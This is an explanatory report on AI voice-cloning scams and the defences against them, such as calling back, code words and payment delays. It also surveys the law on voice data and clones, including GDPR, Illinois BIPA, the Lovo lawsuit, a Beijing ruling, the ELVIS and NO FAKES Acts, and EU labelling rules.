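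This approach works equally well against a clone, a human impostor and a stranger who does not imitate anyone, because the software checks the request rather than the voice. It also avoids some of the problems that spoofing detectors have with compressed sound, as long as the phone can still make out the words. But it can mistake a real emergency for a scam. If Anna really had been arrested and needed money quickly, she might use the same words as a fraudster with her cloned voice. A feature that skipped calls from saved contacts to avoid such mistakes would also miss a fraudster who falsified her number.

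The feature's performance is hard to judge because Google's announcement explained how it works but gave no figures for missed scams or false warnings. The number of warnings issued would not be enough to judge it, because nobody counts a missed scam unless the victim reports it. Even a correct warning does not always work. Brookman quotes a Consumer Reports member from New York who went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson. The teller said it was a scam, but the member was sure the voice was the grandson's and did not believe her.

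### Calling back

The simplest check is to hang up and call the supposed caller on a number from one's own contacts, because a number given during the call may lead to an accomplice. A fraudster can fake the caller ID on an incoming call, but a call to the real person's number normally reaches that person's phone, however good the voice clone was.

The evidence for calling back consists of individual cases. Del Mastro learned the truth as soon as she phoned her daughter. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that another targeted father escaped because his real son happened to call. A mother in Minnesota told Consumer Reports that she heard what sounded like her daughter crying hysterically, then saw on a location-sharing app that her daughter was at home. These cases show that a second channel can expose a fraud even after the voice has convinced the victim, but not how many people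 would remember to use one while frightened.

In the closest experiment, which used the automated caller ViKing, warnings made participants less likely to disclose sensitive information. But the participants were deciding whether to trust a stranger, and the researchers did not test a rule about calling back.

Calling back can fail. Anna may be at work and not answer, and a fraudster who has taken over her phone number would receive the call. Fraudsters also try to prevent the call, either by keeping the victim busy, as Del Mastro's caller did, or by demanding secrecy, as in the alleged $129 million scheme. A company can tell staff in advance that they may always hang up and ring the chief executive back, and that nobody will punish them for the delay.

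### Code words

Kimberly Hyun, the researcher Arshad interviewed, recommends that relatives agree on a secret word, because a listener who cannot rely on the voice needs another way to recognise the caller. She did not test whether families remember the word or ask for it during a frightening call.

Unlike calling back, a code word still works when Anna has lost her phone and has to use a stranger's. It has to be secret, so personal details are a poor substitute. A Consumer Reports member from Massachusetts, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, believed a caller who posed as a nephew and knew family details. Accidental code words sometimes work. A woman in New York recognised a fraud partly because the caller said "Gramma", while her grandson always calls her "Gramma Beth".

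The fraudster can also prevent the victim from asking the supposed relative for the code word, as happened to Del Mastro. She could have demanded the word from the man as proof that he was holding her daughter, but refusing to cooperate without it would have taken great confidence that the kidnapping was false. A family that adopts a code word should therefore also agree on what to do when the caller won't give it. Trying to reach the person another way is usually safest.

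### Second approvers and payment delays

Companies can require two people to approve any large payment, so that deceiving one of them is not enough. This helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If the finance director approves a payment because the chairman says he has already spoken to the chief executive, both approvals depend on the same call.

The alleged $129 million scheme is some evidence that a second approver can work, but only if Brinsa is right that the New York company's back office stopped the transfer.

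A payment delay gives the victim, a colleague or the bank time to notice the fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment they reasonably suspect of being fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Delays help mainly because a bank can cancel a payment before sending it, but afterwards has to try to recover the money. They also hold up genuine payments, so it makes sense to limit them to unusual payments, such as a large first transfer to a new account abroad. The extra time is useful only if somebody uses it to check the payment, since a deceived customer may confirm it again two days later.

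### What might have stopped the Fideuram transfers

Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a fake WhatsApp message in the name of the parent bank's chief executive, and then a call in the voice of a lawyer he knew. A consent check could have hindered the fraudsters only if they used a commercial cloning service, which nobody has established. A list of blocked celebrity voices would be unlikely to include a senior lawyer. Caller-number authentication would not have applied to the WhatsApp message.

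Molesini could have exposed the fraud by ringing the chief executive, Carlo Messina, on a number he already had. The lawyer's call seemed to make this unnecessary, but it confirmed nothing because the fraudsters had arranged it. The finance director could have acted as an independent second approver, but only by contacting Messina or the parent bank's treasury instead of relying on the chairman's instruction.

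Delaying the payments might have limited the loss even if everyone had still believed the voice. Reuters describes a series of transfers and says Fideuram quickly detected irregularities. If the bank had held each payment to a new foreign account for a few days, it might have cancelled some of them before the money reached the network of overseas accounts where investigators lost track of it. The published reports do not give the dates of the transfers or of the first alert, so they do not show how much of the €95 million a delay would have saved.

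## What the law forbids and whom it protects

Calling back can save Anna's father his money, but Anna needs the law to make a company delete her recordings or pay her for using them. No single law covers every misuse of a voice. Some laws govern collecting and selling recordings, others govern copying a voice, and others govern using it to deceive people. These laws also protect different people. If a fraudster uses a clone of Anna's voice to steal from her father, her father has the fraud claim. Anna has a claim only if another law gives her rights over her voice.

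### When a recording counts as biometric data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. Anna's greeting qualifies even without her name if someone could realistically work out who is speaking. A company that keeps the recording needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a contract with her, and has to tell her what it does with the recording. Under the GDPR's definition of personal data, Neon's promise to sell only anonymised calls would be hard to keep.

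Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. A voiceprint fits this definition, but a recording that nobody has analysed does not. Article 9 prohibits companies from using biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

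| What a company does with Anna's greeting | Biometric data? | Does Article 9 prohibit it without an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the recording | No | No, unless her words reveal something like an illness |
| Computes a voiceprint to check who is calling | Yes | Yes |
| Computes a voiceprint to clone her voice | Probably | Doubtful |

A cloning company can argue that the stricter rule does not apply because its purpose is to reproduce a voice, not to identify the speaker. It would still need a legal basis under the ordinary rules, and a company that copied a stranger's voice from her videos and sold it would struggle to find one.

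Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anna can also claim compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must prove the breach harmed them. The harm need not be financial or serious.

### Illinois and the ban on selling voiceprints

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. The strictest state law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008), which lists voiceprints alongside fingerprints and iris scans. Before a company collects or buys a person's voiceprint, it must explain in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and get a signed release. It must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

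BIPA also forbids companies to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from voiceprints. Unlike the rule on disclosure, this ban makes no exception for people who consent. A broad licence like the one Neon's users accepted might therefore not protect a seller in Illinois if what it sold counted as voiceprints.

People can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. Illinois courts don't require them to prove any loss beyond the violation. A 2024 amendment limited how many times one person can recover. If a company unlawfully took Anna's voiceprint in the same way on each of 100 calls, she can now recover once for the collection instead of up to 100 times. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases that were already pending when the amendment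 took effect, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains.

The law has large gaps where companies use voiceprints most. It exempts financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules, state and local agencies, and information captured from patients in a health care setting. Courts have extended the exemption for financial institutions to their suppliers. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) summarises an August 2026 appeals court ruling against a customer of a financial planning firm. The court held that the company the firm had hired to provide voice identification was also exempt.

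In May 2026 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about a voice-authentication company in Georgia. It also rejected the claims against Amazon's cloud business because the alleged conduct did not happen in Illinois (Mealey's *3rd Circuit Panel Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Voiceprint Class Action* (2026)). An Illinois resident who phones her bank may therefore have no BIPA claim against the bank, its voice-authentication supplier or the company whose servers carry the call.

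### Is a recording already a voiceprint?

BIPA does not define "voiceprint", and a case against Meta may settle whether the word covers ordinary recordings. A user sued Meta over voice messages she had sent through its services. Meta argued that it had only recordings, and that a recording alone is not a voiceprint. In 2024 Judge Susan Illston said the plaintiff did not have to show that Meta had identified her. According to Courthouse News Service, it was enough to allege that collecting the data had made Meta "capable of determining their identities".

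In May 2026, Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial because the two sides disputed whether Meta could identify the user from her recordings (MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026)). Meta then asked for permission to appeal immediately, arguing that a recording does not become biometric merely because a company could transform it into something else, if the company has not done so (MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026)).

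The wording favors Meta, since the legislature wrote "voiceprint" and could have written "voice recording". But a rule that counts only finished voiceprints gives weak protection when free software can compute one from a recording in seconds. If the law also counted recordings that could be turned into voiceprints, nearly every voicemail system in Illinois would hold biometric data, because almost any company that stores customer calls could run such software.

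The same question is at issue in nine class actions that Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed in May 2026. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and ElevenLabs among the defendants. *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy, alleges that ElevenLabs took recordings from other platforms, extracted "biometric signatures" and built them into its voice models. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, Google has replied that the complaint against it neither identifies the recordings Google used nor gives facts showing that Google extracted voiceprints.

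Whether a company made a voiceprint could depend on how its system works. A company whose software uses acoustic tokens, as VALL-E does, can more easily argue that it never made one. Only the companies know what their software computed, so the plaintiffs need their cases to last long enough for them to demand the technical records.

The sums at stake can reach billions of dollars. In January 2026 an Illinois judge let users of Apple's voice assistant Siri sue as a group. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) gives an estimate of 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in the state. At $1,000 each, Apple would owe between $2.6 billion and $3.9 billion, but the judge has not decided whether Siri collected voiceprints. Actual payments have been much smaller. The first BIPA settlement over voiceprints, in 2023, gave 330 Whole Foods warehouse workers $300,000,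 or about $900 each before any legal fees.

In August 2026 a California judge also let biometric voice claims proceed against Otter.ai, which makes meeting software (Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026)). The suits against Mercor mostly concern careless security, which plaintiffs can try to prove without showing that anyone computed a voiceprint.

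### The actors who sued Lovo

Privacy law deals with how a company obtained a voice, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, sued Lovo over what it did with theirs. Lovo was one of the voice-cloning services that checked for consent only by having users tick a box when Consumer Reports tested them.

Lovo hired both actors through the freelance website Fiverr, using accounts that did not name the company. It paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings that it promised to use for "research purposes only". It paid Sage $400 in 2019 for what it described as test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in a voice like Lehrman's. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo confirmed in a letter that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, but maintained that it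 had permission.

Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, the judge's ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, assumed that the actors' account was true and asked which laws Lovo would then have broken:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continued | The messages on Fiverr could count as a written agreement that limited the use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Continued | "Voice" in the statute includes a digital copy |
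| New York consumer law | Continued | Lovo had promised subscribers commercial rights that it could not give |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Continued | Lovo had played part of it to investors |
| Copyright, use of recordings for training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, the cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
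| False endorsement, under federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors had not shown that their voices worked like trademarks |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no loss of the kind New York compensates |

Copyright protects a particular recording, not the voice in it, so an actor who owns every recording she has ever made still cannot use copyright to stop someone from generating new sentences with a clone of her voice.

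The New York Civil Rights Law filled that gap. A claimant has to show that the company used her voice in New York for advertising or trade without her written consent. Lovo argued that because the legislature had added a rule on digital replicas of dead people, living people had no such protection. Judge Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image of a living person can count as a portrait. Lovo had given the clones invented names, but this did not protect it from the claim.

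New York allows one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had used the voices for longer than that. But republication restarts that period, and Oetken found it plausible that a voice clone is republished each time it produces a new clip. He also warned that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under the same law, even though Lovo had told them they could use the voices commercially.

The actors filed a new version of their training claim at the end of July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it. Before the hearing, Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) informed the court that the company had filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026. The filing stopped the case. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo put its assets at $245,224, a small sum to divide among a class of voice actors. Nobody has ruled on whether the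 actors' account is true, and the trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Lawyers will still use the decision because it is the most detailed American ruling on voice clones.

### A recognisable voice in Beijing

A Chinese voice actor, whom the court calls Yin, got a final judgment in a case over a clone of her voice. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has summarized the case. Yin made a recording for Company A, which passed it to Company B. Company B used it to make software that could read any text in her voice, and Company C bought the software and built it into its own product. Yin discovered the clone in videos on short-video platforms.

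In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Yin's rights in her voice extended to the clone. China's Civil Code protects voices by applying the rules on a person's image. The court asked whether the public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the synthetic voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation, and found that they could. It also held that having a legitimate recording did not entitle Company A to have her voice cloned.

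Companies A and B had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) of the 600,000 she asked for. Company C had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that the voice was licensed, so it owed an apology but no money. Nobody appealed, and the judgment became final (CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024)). A New York court might treat an innocent buyer less leniently, given Oetken's warning to Lovo's subscribers.

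The Beijing ruling does not guarantee success elsewhere in China. In December 2024 a court in Chengdu rejected a similar claim by another professional voice actor, who was not widely known (Marks & Clerk's *China*). Recognition is easier to prove for a famous voice, which is a problem for someone like Anna.

### Laws written for cloned voices

Tennessee, home of much of the American music industry, was the first US state to amend its law to address AI voices. Its ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024 and gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice. The act defines a voice as any sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes their voice without permission, or who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A general-purpose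 cloning service would argue that its primary purpose is lawful. The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, including news, commentary and parody.

Congress is considering a national version, the NO FAKES Act. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) says the bill would give every individual a new intellectual property right and make those who produce or distribute an unauthorised digital replica liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, the latest step recorded in *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill gives nobody any rights yet, because it still has to pass the full Senate and the House. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

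Denmark proposed a similar right in its copyright law. According to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), anyone who made a realistic imitation of a person available to the public would need that person's consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would in principle be exempt. The draft named 1 July 2026 as its starting date, but a month before then the European Commission's IP Helpdesk still described the rules as proposed in *Denmark’s proposed copyright rules* (2026). Anyone relying on them should first check that parliament has passed them. Cyprus's parliament adopted a right against deepfake imitations in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

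### Deceptive calls

Existing fraud law covers scams that use a cloned voice. A prosecutor has to prove that the caller deliberately lied to get money, but not that he used a clone. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution. The hard part is finding the caller and, as in the alleged $129 million scheme, getting him extradited.

Rules on automated calls can apply even when nobody loses money. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally prohibits calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to people who have not agreed to them. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, count as "artificial". The recipient can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller knowingly broke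 the law.

The FCC's ruling restricts AI robocalls but still lets callers use synthetic voices with consent or in an emergency. It is unclear whether a fraudster who talks live through voice conversion is using an artificial voice under the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this statute, so each court can now decide for itself, though a cloned voice easily fits the word "artificial".

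In the New Hampshire case, the outcome depended on the charge. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, but a state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

Refund rules may help Anna's father more than any of this. Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK. He would not have to find the fraudster or prove the voice was fake. American law generally doesn't require refunds for customers who sent the money themselves.

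### Labels on synthetic speech

The EU's AI Act and Chinese rules both require labels on synthetic audio. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide voice generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it, for example with a watermark. Those who use AI to create a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which would apply to an automated phone agent.

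AI generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That period has just ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL's *AI Act Update*). The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) warns companies not to confuse the two dates.

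Article 50 also covers systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data or infer their emotions, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* notes. A company that guessed callers' ages from their voiceprints might therefore have to tell them it was doing so, even if it never tried to find out their names.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Synthetic audio needs a label that people can hear, such as a spoken notice or a distinctive sound, and a second label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to look for the metadata and warn their users. A provider may supply audio without the audible label to a customer who asks for it and accepts responsibility. The provider then has to keep a record of the customer for at least six months, and that record could be more useful to an investigator than the label.

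Both sets of rules deter companies that have a business to lose, but not fraudsters. If a company breaks the AI Act's labelling rules, Anna can complain to the authorities, but the act does not give her a right to damages.

### Whom Anna could sue

Suppose an app recorded Anna's calls without her consent and sold them to a cloning company, which offered her voice to its customers under an invented name. One of them used it to take $5,000 from her father. Her position would depend heavily on where she lived and where the companies operated:

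| Wrong | Defendant | Place | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and sale | The app and the buyer | Illinois | They obtained or sold her voiceprint in breach of BIPA, and enough of this happened in Illinois |
| Recording and sale | The app and the buyer | EU | They mishandled data that could identify her, and this harmed her |
| Cloning | The cloning company, perhaps its business customers | New York | They used her voice in the state for advertising or trade without written consent |
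| Cloning | The cloning company | Tennessee | The voice is readily identifiable as hers, and the company knew it had no permission |
| Cloning | The cloning company and its supplier | China | The relevant public can recognise her in the clone, and the company was at fault if she wants compensation |
| The call | The fraudster | Any of these | The fraudster lied, and her father believed it and lost money |

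Anna would first have to find out that her voice had been cloned. Lehrman and Sage found out because they happened to hear a podcast, and their profession had trained them and their colleagues to notice small differences between voices. Few people outside the hospital would recognise Anna's voice. Her relatives and colleagues could testify, and an expert could compare voiceprints, but a high similarity score would not show that the public recognises her or that the clone came from her recordings. The actors had a letter from Lovo admitting that it had used their recordings. Without such an admission, Anna would need a court to order the company to reveal where it got the voice.

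She would also have to choose the right defendant. The fraudster did the most harm but is the hardest to reach. The app and the cloning company are easier to find, but proving that they broke a privacy law would not automatically make them responsible for the $5,000. Her father would have to connect their conduct to a crime that someone else chose to commit, and the companies would blame that person.

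Winning a case against a foreign company may not be enough, because the claimant still has to collect from the company's assets, and foreign courts do not enforce every judgment. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from online photographs, tens of millions of euros. The company argues that EU law does not apply to it. A small voice-cloning service with no European office could argue the same.

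### How far should a right to one's voice go?

The case for a stronger right begins with the gaps in Anna's protection. BIPA is mostly about collection, New York's law about commercial use, and fraud law about money. A stranger in New York who clones her voice to humiliate her in front of her colleagues, and earns nothing from it, might violate none of them. Her protection also changes when she moves to another state. A national right would close some of these gaps and give platforms a clear reason to take down a clone. Famous people needed it less, since an American appeals court had already protected the singer Bette Midler from a human sound-alike in a car advertisement in 1988.

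The NO FAKES Act's sponsors also promise protection against scammers. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Blackburn argues that AI should not give scammers "a free pass". Fraudsters already risk 20 years in prison, so a civil claim would hardly deter them. The bill would matter more to companies that supply or host clones.

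Opponents of the bill worry that platforms will remove too much if they face heavy penalties for leaving a clone online and little penalty for removing lawful speech. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports this objection from NetChoice, a technology trade group, and mentions penalties of up to $750,000. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the bill. Three Republican senators raised free speech concerns even as the committee approved it unanimously, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

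An exemption for parody solves only part of this problem. A comedian who clones a president's voice may win in court, but a platform that receives a complaint has to decide quickly, without a court's guidance. The more convincing the imitation, the harder it is to tell a joke from a deception when the clip circulates without its context. Labeling the voice as synthetic could help with parody, since the audience can still find it funny, but it would not help an actor who loses work to a clone of her own voice.

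Rights based on recognition could also be enforced against people who have copied nobody. Tang and Groh's listeners sometimes mistook two similar-sounding people for one. If a company licensed the voice of one such person, the other might believe that the company had stolen hers. A sensible law would therefore require both resemblance and evidence of copying, such as the source recording or the company's records. That would protect honest sound-alikes, but it would make Anna's case harder to prove unless cloning companies also had to keep records of whose recordings they used.
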